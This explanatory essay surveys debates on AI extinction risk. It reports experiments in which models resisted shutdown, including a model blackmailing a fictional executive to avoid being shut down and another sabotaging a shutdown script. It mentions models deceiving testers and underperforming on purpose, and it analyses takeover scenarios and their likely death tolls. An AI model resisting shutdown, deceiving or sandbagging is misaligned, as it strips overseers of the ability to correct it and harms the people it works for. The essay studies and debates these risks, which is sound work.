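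Carlsmith grants that slightly wrong long-term goals could ruin the future if a superintelligence pursued them with full force. But he thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses options such as deceiving people or seizing control. A refusal can work even if the AI's reasons for it are strange, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use despite making errors no human would make. He admits that an AI might find a harmful plan its refusals don't cover, or might fake good behaviour during training, and that the refusals have to hold the first time a failure would be fatal. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but still calls relying on it "extremely dangerous".

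Harms has a different objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He argues that if slaveholders had used it, their AI would have learned to defend slavery, and that raters today similarly teach models to flatter them. This is a serious problem for the quality of the future but weaker evidence of extinction, since an AI that copied its trainers' moral errors would probably also copy their wish to stay alive.

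### How each side reads the behaviour of current models

In June 2025 Anthropic reported experiments that placed models from several developers in a fictional company. In one, the model learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of trials. Pessimists see this as an early form of the self-preservation they predicted. Optimists point out that the experimenters had designed the situation to leave few other options.

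Shutdown tests have led to a similar argument. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down mid-task. The sabotage stopped when researchers at Google DeepMind changed the instructions to say that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, which suggests that conflicting instructions had caused much of it. Palisade later found that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but did not always end it.

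Shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that models in tests had deceived people, resisted shutdown and deliberately underperformed, but mostly for reasons a person could recognise, such as completing the task or being helpful. He had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange long-term goal, though he added that this could change fast. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had published some of the models' reasoning from their tests, and he found parts of it creepy and suggestive of an alien mind.

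He complains that pessimists count Sydney, the hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't count the rarity of such incidents as a sign that it is easy. Harms rejects the premise that well-behaved models are aligned. He thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that current models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm when they go wrong. Lawfare's review of the book notes that much has changed in AI since 2022 while Yudkowsky's pessimism has stayed the same.

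Good behaviour by AI models is weaker evidence that alignment is easy if the models would probably behave well even if alignment were hard. Suppose a person gives a 50% chance that alignment is easy, and thinks the good behaviour seen so far had a 90% chance of occurring in that case. If it had only a 30% chance with hard alignment, Bayes' rule raises the 50% to 75%. If weak models would look friendly 80% of the time even with hard alignment, as Harms's view suggests, the 50% rises only to 53%. Harms can therefore consistently learn little from a polite chatbot, but he should learn equally little from a rude one unless rudeness is much more likely when alignment is hard.

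## Whether people would survive under AI control

A misaligned AI that takes power might leave people alive, so the chance of an AI takeover differs from the chance of extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover would kill about half of all living people, averaged over possible outcomes, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Both sides accept that people would die out if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep them alive, probably because industrial growth would destroy the conditions people need to survive. They disagree about whether an AI would have such a reason, and whether a weak reason would be enough for people to survive.

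### The cost of sparing people

Greenblatt expects delay to be the main drawback, for AI systems, of keeping people alive. Systems trying to expand industry as fast as possible would first have to move people into shelters, or hold off on projects that would ruin the Earth's environment. He thinks the shelters would delay them by less than a year, and probably less than a month. Distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach as the universe expands, so a delay would reduce the resources available to the AI, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth. Keeping the Earth itself habitable would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

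In a comment on *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Greenblatt describes a violent takeover after which the AI systems give the survivors perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of all resources. For scale, the Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and people now use about 20 terawatts (2 × 10^13 watts). The last column divides each share among eight billion people.

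| Share of the Sun's output | Power | Compared with the sunlight that reaches Earth | Compared with present energy use | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billionth | 3.8 × 10^17 watts | 2.2 times as much | 19,000 times | 48 megawatts |
| A trillionth | 3.8 × 10^14 watts | 0.2% | 19 times | 48 kilowatts |

People now use about 2.5 kilowatts each, but a human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. A trillionth of the Sun's output could therefore in principle power 3.8 trillion bodies. Growing food wastes most of the light, though. If crops turned 0.1% of it into food, a trillionth would feed 3.8 billion people, less than half the present population, and the rest would need something more efficient than farming. Greenblatt's fractions also apply to everything the AI systems eventually control, which could be far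 more than one star; if they controlled a billion galaxies, a billionth would be one galaxy.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't spare Earth just because doing so would take little energy. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he can afford it. Soares adds, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI trying to expand quickly would want the energy stored in living things. He recalled from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there, and a faster start could let the AI reach more galaxies. Greenblatt agrees that the small energy loss alone wouldn't protect people, and his estimate depends on the AI having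 some motive to keep them alive.

### Motives for keeping people alive

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a very small motive of this kind. The motive could come from the AI's own preferences. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* attributes to Christiano the view that AI could plausibly be somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because people protect some animals but keep billions of others in factory farms. Greenblatt describes an AI that gives some weight to the wishes of whoever already exists. He doubts that humans who met aliens on the aliens' home planet would kill them for the raw materials, and he thinks ordinary commercial training is reasonably likely to give AI a similar slight preference.

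He gives somewhat more weight to trade, though not to trade between people and the AI. Some optimists hope that comparative advantage would protect people. This is the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the labour one country needs from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the principle only compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the weaker party's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to cover the cost of their hay.

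Greenblatt suggests that an AI might keep humans alive because others would reward it for doing so. It might one day meet aliens who would do this. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. Or it might spare people out of caution, in case it is in a simulation whose makers reward AIs that do so. He admits that it's unclear how these mechanisms would work out, and the AI would have to care about at least one of them.

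Even if the AI has a small motive to spare people, he sees a 20% chance that industrial expansion would kill them anyway. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, several AIs might be locked in an industrial race, or an AI might never act on such a minor priority. Multiplying the 85% chance of a small motive by the 80% chance that it is enough gives 68%. One reader of his notes could not go above 10–15% for the AI caring even a little, which would reduce the 68% to at most 12%. Much of the disagreement about survival is therefore about the probability that an AI would care even a little, which no experiment has measured.

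The reader reasoned that a takeover happens only if alignment has failed, and that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way could probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a good reason to lower the 85%, but perhaps not by that much, because an AI might want power and still prefer not to kill, as some human rulers do.

Greenblatt's argument also depends on what "slight" concern means. An AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, yet prefer one more solar system full of computers to a solar system with people in it. Such an AI would not spare anyone, because sparing people always takes resources it could use for something else. The argument requires an AI that would give up a tiny share of its resources even when that share is enormous in absolute terms.

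### Whether slight concern would leave people free

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would help people much if an AI cared about them a little. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement, they imagine an AI that picks up millions or billions of preferences from its training data and spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They expect its other preferences to distort this one. People who value nature would probably still remove the parasites that torment animals if they could. An AI that valued people might likewise change them to suit its other preferences.

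The goal is also open to many interpretations. An AI could grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It could count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They have a similar objection to the plan of Elon Musk's company xAI, which hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would keep people alive because they generate truths and inspire curiosity. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, elsewhere in the supplement, they treat this as a common mistake, since people are rarely the best means to such an end.

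Several of these examples are stronger evidence against a good life than against survival, because the people in them stay alive for a very long time. A long list of bad interpretations also doesn't show that an AI would be likely to choose one. An AI that cared about what people actually want would have a reason not to edit them. In a reply to Greenblatt, Soares said humanity would at best end up as "something like zoo animals". He acknowledged that some people think AIs are likely to sell backup copies of humans to aliens, but he considers that outcome too exotic and too similar to death to weaken the basic warning.

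### Deaths during the takeover

An AI willing to let people live once it was in control might still kill most of them to gain control. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks why it would leave "clever antagonists" behind it. The danger is greatest if the AI is only somewhat more capable than humanity, since people could then fire missiles at it or build a rival. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill many people.

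Greenblatt points out that human coups usually kill only a small part of a country's population. Critics replied that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI would not. He has a better argument that people would survive a takeover in which AI systems gain power slowly. Early on, mass killing would provoke a strong response and alienate human allies, and by the time the AI systems could kill safely, they would have little need to. This argument doesn't cover a rushed takeover by an AI that fears a rival. Another reader suggested that such an AI could start a nuclear war. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of all people.

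Greenblatt adds these routes together to get his total. He gives a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes extinction and a 4% chance that an AI causes it because it wants to kill people or do something equally bad to them. If expansion doesn't kill everyone, the takeover itself has a 5% chance of doing so. Together these give roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of all people. Christiano's 2023 figures also implied 50%, but for the chance that most people die in a takeover, not for expected deaths. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

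### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this process gradual disempowerment in 2025. They examine how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Jedlička summarises their argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

In the gradual disempowerment scenario, employers replace workers with AI because it does the work better, and later hand over business decisions too. Most people lose their wages and the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Meanwhile, AI systems produce more and more of what people read, watch and discuss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes much of the argument but accepts that a culture that harms people can persist when machines do all the work. Until now, a culture had to keep its people alive and productive to survive.

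Governments also need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives them a practical reason to treat citizens well. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that gets its revenue and soldiers from machines loses much less by neglecting its citizens, especially if AI systems also draft and carry out its laws.

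Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People without income have less political influence, and a state that doesn't need them has less reason to protect their income. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become permanent and might end in extinction, because a thriving population needs a substantial share of the world's resources. This is consistent with the tiny fractions Greenblatt describes, because feeding eight billion people takes a large share of resources while industry is limited to Earth, and a negligible share only after industry has spread into space.

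The main economic objection is that people would still own property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do earn money, governments can tax it. If AI systems received 90% of all income and governments gave half of that to people, people would have 55% of the total. But only a minority own much capital, and the tax works only if the state still acts for its citizens, which is one of the points in dispute. The objection is a better reason to expect a small elite to keep power than to expect most people to.

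*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this and treats extreme concentration of power as the more serious danger. If AI is aligned, a few dozen leaders of states and companies could ask it whether they were about to lose control, and they would have a strong incentive to act on the answer. The essay estimates that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It adds that a slow process leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to aligned AI might be an improvement because people are often selfish and incompetent. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* likewise thinks that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem.

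The best reply to these objections is that competition may push managers to hand over control even if they would prefer to keep it. A company that lets its AI make every decision may grow faster than a rival that waits for human approval. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sketches a world with about twenty leading AI companies in which people come to accept flattering, somewhat misaligned AI because it gives them an edge over those who refuse it. This scenario requires AI that is misaligned enough to serve people badly but not enough to seek power. The essay argues that this state is unlikely to last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging it.

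Jedlička objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs and influence also organise, vote and strike, and the expectation of advanced AI could cause major conflict before it arrives. This makes a smooth decline into irrelevance less likely. It is weaker evidence that people would win, since Jedlička also expects conflict to be disruptive, and protest is somewhat less effective when nobody needs the protesters' labour.

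### Whether survival under AI rule counts as non-catastrophic

Greenblatt objected to Rosenberg and colleagues' definition of existential catastrophe, which covers only extinction and a collapse of population or output lasting a million years. He said it captures only about a quarter of the AI takeover catastrophe he expects, because he thinks the economy would usually boom and some people would usually survive. Someone who agreed with that fraction and saw a 20% chance of such a catastrophe would report 5% under this definition, and the other 15 points would look like survival. The researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but struggled to state precisely what would count as an unrecoverable dystopia.

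Besides the violent takeover with a tiny share for survivors, Greenblatt lists four cases that the definition misses:

- AI systems take over a laboratory, ally with a powerful country and slowly come to dominate it, without ever finding it useful to kill large numbers of people.
- AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up with most of the wealth and power.
- AI systems keep people for purposes of their own, such as gloating over them or making them perform some activity.
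- AI systems kill nearly everyone but freeze fewer than a million people, and later give humanity a moderate amount of resources.

He expects people to disagree about the first two, in which everyone now alive might live a full and comfortable life. He still calls them existential catastrophes, because AI systems that do not represent human interests would control almost everything people could have achieved in the long run. These systems could also kill or torture people at any time. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and in their poison comparison they liken this kind of survival to a miracle cure that leaves the drinker paralysed from the neck down.

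All of Greenblatt's cases damage humanity's long-run prospects, so all are catastrophic in the strict sense. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could reasonably accept the first two. An estimate of the probability of survival should therefore state how much of that probability comes from outcomes in which people live comfortably under AI rule. Greenblatt treats successors that humanity chose, including uploads, as human, so he does not count every transfer of power to non-biological minds as a loss.

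An AI could also keep people alive but change them. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI rewires people without their informed consent so that they approve of it, or otherwise turns them into extremely different people. Changes that people freely choose do not count. Consent is harder to judge if the AI controls the alternatives, for example by making people choose between a bare life in a shelter and a far richer one as an upload. One reader thought most people would choose to be uploaded but called their consent ambiguous, and another thought many religious people would rather die than be uploaded.

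Yudkowsky and Soares describe a slower version, in which an AI lets humanity develop but nudges each change towards its own strange preferences. Nobody dies or undergoes forced surgery, and every generation might approve of the next. Later generations could be enhanced humans, with better memories and lifespans of thousands of years, but they would still be living under an AI takeover, with values the AI had chosen for them.

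## Human enhancement before superintelligence

People could also enhance themselves before anyone builds superintelligence, while they can still choose the changes. One plan is to halt AI development, make some people much more intelligent, and let them solve alignment. Another is to keep developing AI and connect it to human brains so that people can keep up with it. Either plan raises the chance of survival only if the enhancement is strong and early enough. The methods available in 2026 are weak, and the stronger ones would probably take decades to produce working researchers.

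### Smarter researchers during a halt to AI

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that alignment looks solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers. They think the main problem is that people can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. Alchemists, for example, were wrongly sure they were learning to turn lead into gold. Scientists usually recover from such mistakes because experiments expose them, but a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone.

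Their example of better thinking is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. This is a guess, because nobody has enhanced a person that far. There is some reason to doubt it, since Isaac Newton was an exceptionally able scientist and still spent decades on alchemy.

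Many AI researchers would rather have AI do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that the best humans can't would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposals were safe. Enhanced humans would at least have ordinary human motives. They would also only need to be smart enough to design a superintelligence properly, not superintelligent themselves.

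The plan first requires a halt to frontier AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares think that enhanced researchers could not win a race against AI companies and that a large number of them would need years or decades of work. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow narrow AI for biotechnology, which might speed up enhancement. They call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work and want humanity to pursue several other plans alongside it.

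### Merging to keep pace

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for merging humans with AI in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He wrote that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first, and that two species which both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put humans and AI on one team. Otherwise, he guessed, humanity would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away.

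Altman used the word "merge" loosely. He thought the merge had already begun with phones and social media, and that it might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Neither would necessarily give people and AI the same interests. A person can depend on a chatbot whose goals differ from their own, and Altman complained that algorithms had made him addicted to the internet. The Nation (2026) reports that in May 2026 he described OpenAI's aim as building tools to "augment and elevate people", a more modest ambition than a merge.

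Elon Musk gives a similar reason for Neuralink, his brain-implant company. In Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he says that humans pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming much smarter than them, and he thinks AI could do the same to people. He hopes that Neuralink will achieve a "symbiosis" between humans and AI and spread intelligence widely enough that nobody has a monopoly on it. Ma (2024), in *Fortune*, reports that Musk still described symbiosis as the long-term goal, to be achieved by raising the rate at which people can communicate.

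Musk thinks the main obstacle is bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between brain and computer. ITPro's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with AI to survive* reports him saying that computers communicate at a trillion bits per second and people at about 10. He suggested that a faster interface "maybe solves the control problem". A faster interface could help somewhat by letting a person see what an AI is doing and correct it sooner. But it gives the AI no new reason to obey, and it might give a misaligned AI more direct influence over the person's thoughts. If the AI also thinks far faster than its users, competition would still reward people who let it act without waiting for them.

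Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs to pursue the idea. The company raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI is an investor, and its announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), describes the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence. According to TechInformed's report on the company's launch post, Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, reach deep into the brain with ultrasound, and avoid implants in brain tissue. OpenAI expects AI to speed up this research and to interpret users' intentions from weak and noisy signals. Its announcement gives no date for a product.

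### Embryo selection

Embryo selection is the only genetic route that parents can already use. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the DNA of each embryo, and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. For intelligence, the average gain in IQ points compared with a random choice is roughly

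gain = 15 × E × r / √2

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, E is how far the best of n random draws lies above average (1.16 standard deviations for five embryos, 1.54 for ten), and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The √2 is there because genetic variance among siblings is half that of the whole population.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives the best-known early estimate, a gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces the table containing this figure. The estimate assumes that the predicted IQs of sibling embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That would require a genetic score that explains half of all variation in IQ, and no such score existed.

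Later estimates used real polygenic scores. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) simulated embryos from real people's genomes and found that selecting among five embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* and *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, written by a geneticist, also estimate the maximum gain, which would come from the best score that common genetic variants could support.

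| Estimate | Embryos | Share of IQ variation the score explains | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10 | 50%, assumed | 11.5 points |
| Gwern, ceiling | 10 | 33% | 9 points |
| *Science fictions*, ceiling | 10 | 14% | 6 points |
| Gwern, best score in 2016 | 10 | far below the ceiling | 3 points |
| Karavani and colleagues | 5 | scores available in 2019 | 2.5 points |

The ceilings differ because the lower one counts only what a score can predict among siblings. Among strangers, part of a score's predictive power comes from differences in family background, but embryos of the same parents share that background. The lower ceiling is therefore more relevant for embryo selection, although it could rise if researchers measured intelligence more accurately or included rare variants. Increasing the number of embryos from ten to a thousand only about doubles the gain.

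In practice couples would gain less. Many embryos don't survive storage or implantation, and when Gwern modelled these losses with data from two groups of patients, the expected gain from a 2016 score fell below one point. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the team behind the 2019 simulation, adds that five is a typical number of embryos and that the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry. The result for any one family could also differ greatly from the average. When the team looked at large families, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

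A small average gain can still matter at the top of the distribution. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. With a gain of 6 points, about 1 in 215 of the selected children would. Gwern doubts that much more than 10% of the US population would ever use the method, and if 10% did, the total number of people above 145 would rise by about a quarter. This would be useful for research, but it wouldn't produce the people smarter than Einstein that Yudkowsky and Soares's plan requires. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of selection alone over fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic.

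They placed more hope in iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Gwern estimates that perhaps a dozen rounds could raise a trait by many standard deviations. Even a gain of three or four standard deviations in intelligence, or 45 to 60 IQ points, would put an average child among the most intelligent people alive. The main obstacle, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from human stem cells. Gwern put the method more than ten years away and thought it might not be feasible for decades. Nobody knows how a person so far outside the natural range would develop.

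Companies already sell embryo selection for intelligence and health. Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard of accuracy and that companies face few consequences for misleading advertising, so a company's claimed gain is weak evidence of a real gain.

### Gene editing

Gene editing changes DNA directly, so the number of embryos doesn't limit the gain. But thousands of variants influence intelligence, each with a tiny effect. If one edit added a tenth of an IQ point, 15 points would take 150 edits. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score doesn't require this information, because a variant with no effect can still predict intelligence if it lies near one that has an effect. Each additional edit also risks damaging the cell.

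Clinical gene editing still targets single genes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a dangerous liver disorder by correcting one mutation in his liver cells. We can learn little from either case about editing hundreds of variants that affect the brain.

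In the discussion under *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a participant who works on gene editing reports slow but significant progress in editing efficiency. Another expects strong genetic engineering of embryos to matter on a scale of decades. If time is short, editing the brain cells of living adults would be the most valuable version, because it avoids the wait for children to grow up. But it is harder, because the edits would have to reach a large share of the brain's cells, and some genetic variants may act only while the brain is forming. Gwern also considers writing a whole genome from scratch, at a cost of around a billion dollars and with a delay of more than fifteen years.

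### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces record signals from neurons, and software learns to translate the signals into movements or words. These interfaces have improved quickly for people with paralysis. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a man paralysed from the neck down could type 90 characters a minute by imagining he was writing by hand. Two years later Willett's team decoded attempted speech from a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Nicholas Card and colleagues reached 97.5% accuracy in 2024 with another ALS patient, who used the system for conversation at about 32 words a minute. In 2025 the same patient could speak almost instantly in a synthetic voice, change its intonation and sing short melodies.

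These are large benefits for people who cannot speak, but a healthy person would have gained nothing from the implants, because ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. Neuralink has tested its own device in people with paralysis since January 2024. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore enhancing healthy people only after showing that the device is consistently safe.

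Bostrom doubts that brain implants would add much for healthy people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which *SRG 4* summarises, he argues that people can get most of the benefit by looking at a screen, without brain surgery. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits a second to the brain, which has a large region devoted to interpreting them. A researcher interviewed in the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* likewise says that people see words faster than they can understand them, and have enough muscles to type faster than they can think of what to say.

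Musk's figure of 10 bits per second may support Bostrom's argument better than it supports the case for Neuralink. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated about the same rate in 2025 from tasks such as typing and speaking, and concluded that thought itself is this slow. If they are right, most of the added bandwidth of a faster brain-computer interface would go unused.

The best reply is that an interface might also supply memories, or pick up an intention before the person has put it into words, rather than only transmit finished thoughts. Bostrom objects that each brain stores concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format to read. Modern decoders weaken this objection somewhat, because they learn the patterns of an individual brain. But the speech systems read commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat, which are far simpler than ideas. These systems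 show that software can decode attempted speech, but there is no comparable result for making someone think better.

### Whole-brain emulation

Brain emulation would be the most powerful enhancement if it worked, because an uploaded researcher could run at high speed and copy themselves. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for scanning, modelling and simulating a human brain. They estimated that the simulation would need around 10^18 operations per second if a network of simple spiking neurons was detailed enough, and 10^22 if it had to model each cell's electrical behaviour. If the electrical model was detailed enough, they expected human emulations to be possible before the middle of the century.

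The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reassessed the field against that roadmap. It treats recording the activity of living brains as a separate requirement, alongside mapping their structure and building the models, because a map of the wiring doesn't fully determine how the neurons behave. For example, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986, but decades later modellers still could not reproduce everything the worm does.

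Brain mapping has advanced a long way since 2008. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A simple simulation built on that map correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. AI could greatly speed up the mapping of a human brain by tracing neurons in the images, but in that case advanced AI might well arrive before the first human brain emulation.

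### Which would come first

A child from an embryo selected now would be born in 2027 and could begin a research career around 2050. Forecasts differ on how likely advanced AI is to arrive before then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The survey concerned a commercial AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that such an AI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-run questions, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

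The chance that the milestone has not arrived by 2050 is therefore

1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

Iterated selection would take longer. If scientists could start in 2036 and needed about six years for a dozen rounds, the first children would begin research around 2065. By then the chance falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%. These results combine two group medians, so they may not match any one expert's view.

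Leaders of AI companies expect much earlier dates. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). Three thousand days from then is late 2032. By July 2026 he was thinking about what comes after superintelligent AI, according to Fortune (2026). Altman gave no probability, so this calculation assumes a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2032, and that the chance it is still absent keeps halving every six years. The chance that it is still absent in 2050 is then 0.5^4, or about 6%.

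A halt to AI development would change these figures. The table assumes a halt that starts now, lasts fifteen years, and delays every later date by the same amount.

| Forecast | Not arrived by 2050 | Not arrived by 2065 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, no halt | 60% | 40% |
| LEAP experts, 15-year halt | over 80% | 60% |
| Based on Altman's date, no halt | 6% | 1% |
| Based on Altman's date, 15-year halt | 35% | 6% |

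A real halt would probably gain less time. Computers and algorithms might keep improving during it, so development would resume from a more advanced point, and some country might cheat. If the halt had only a 30% chance of holding and otherwise made no difference, the 35% would drop to 15%.

The LEAP dates may be too late. The same panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. The panel seems to have underestimated near-term progress, so it may also have underestimated progress over the next few decades, although progress on software tasks doesn't translate directly into a date for AI that outperforms professionals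 in every field.

Having enough time is only one condition. The 2050 column applies to ordinary embryo selection, which gains a few IQ points, while methods that might produce people more intelligent than Einstein belong in the 2065 column or later. Suppose, as an invented example, that such a method has a 30% chance of working if there is enough time, and that it raises the chance of surviving superintelligence from 50% to 75%. With no halt, the LEAP dates give a 40% chance of enough time, so the method adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 25, or 3 percentage points, to the overall chance of survival. With Altman's date, it adds less than a tenth of a point. If AI development stopped until 2065, it would add 7.5 points. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares treat the halt as the essential step and are willing to disagree with their allies about enhancement.

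Merging with AI doesn't require waiting for children to grow up, but it may also come after human-level AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. On those dates, people would have to survive about sixteen years of AI at or above their own level before the merge could protect them. Merge Labs relies on AI for its research, which also suggests that advanced AI would come before the merge.

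### Objections to enhancing people first

Smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion remarks that smarter people can also think of more dangerous ideas. Another rewrites the mathematician I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion to apply to people. In this version, an "ultraintelligent person" could produce even better people, who would leave everyone else far behind. Bostrom expects most routes to greater intelligence to eventually lead to machine superintelligence.

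tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, replies with Bostrom's reversal test, which asks people who oppose a change in one direction whether they would favour the opposite change. Making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, tsvibt argues, and it would be a strange coincidence if present intelligence happened to be the safest level. So raising it would probably reduce the risk.

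The first premise is the weak point. A less intelligent humanity might never build superintelligence, and someone who thinks superintelligence is by far the greatest danger could reasonably consider that safer. The test works better during a halt, when extra intelligence can go into alignment without also speeding up a race. If companies are still competing, many enhanced researchers would presumably take the same jobs that talented people take now, and it is unclear whether safety or capabilities would gain more.

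Enhancement might also change people's values or tempt them to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares think modestly enhanced people would keep the same basic emotions and brain structure as everyone else. They accept that a power grab is a legitimate worry, and propose choosing visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly, and putting them in an institution with good incentives. Embryos can't be chosen this way because nobody has yet seen their character. Embryo selection can also bring unintended traits. Carmi Lab notes that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with a higher risk of anorexia and autism. Uploads would be a more serious danger. In Bostrom's example, one upload gets ahead and stops others from following.

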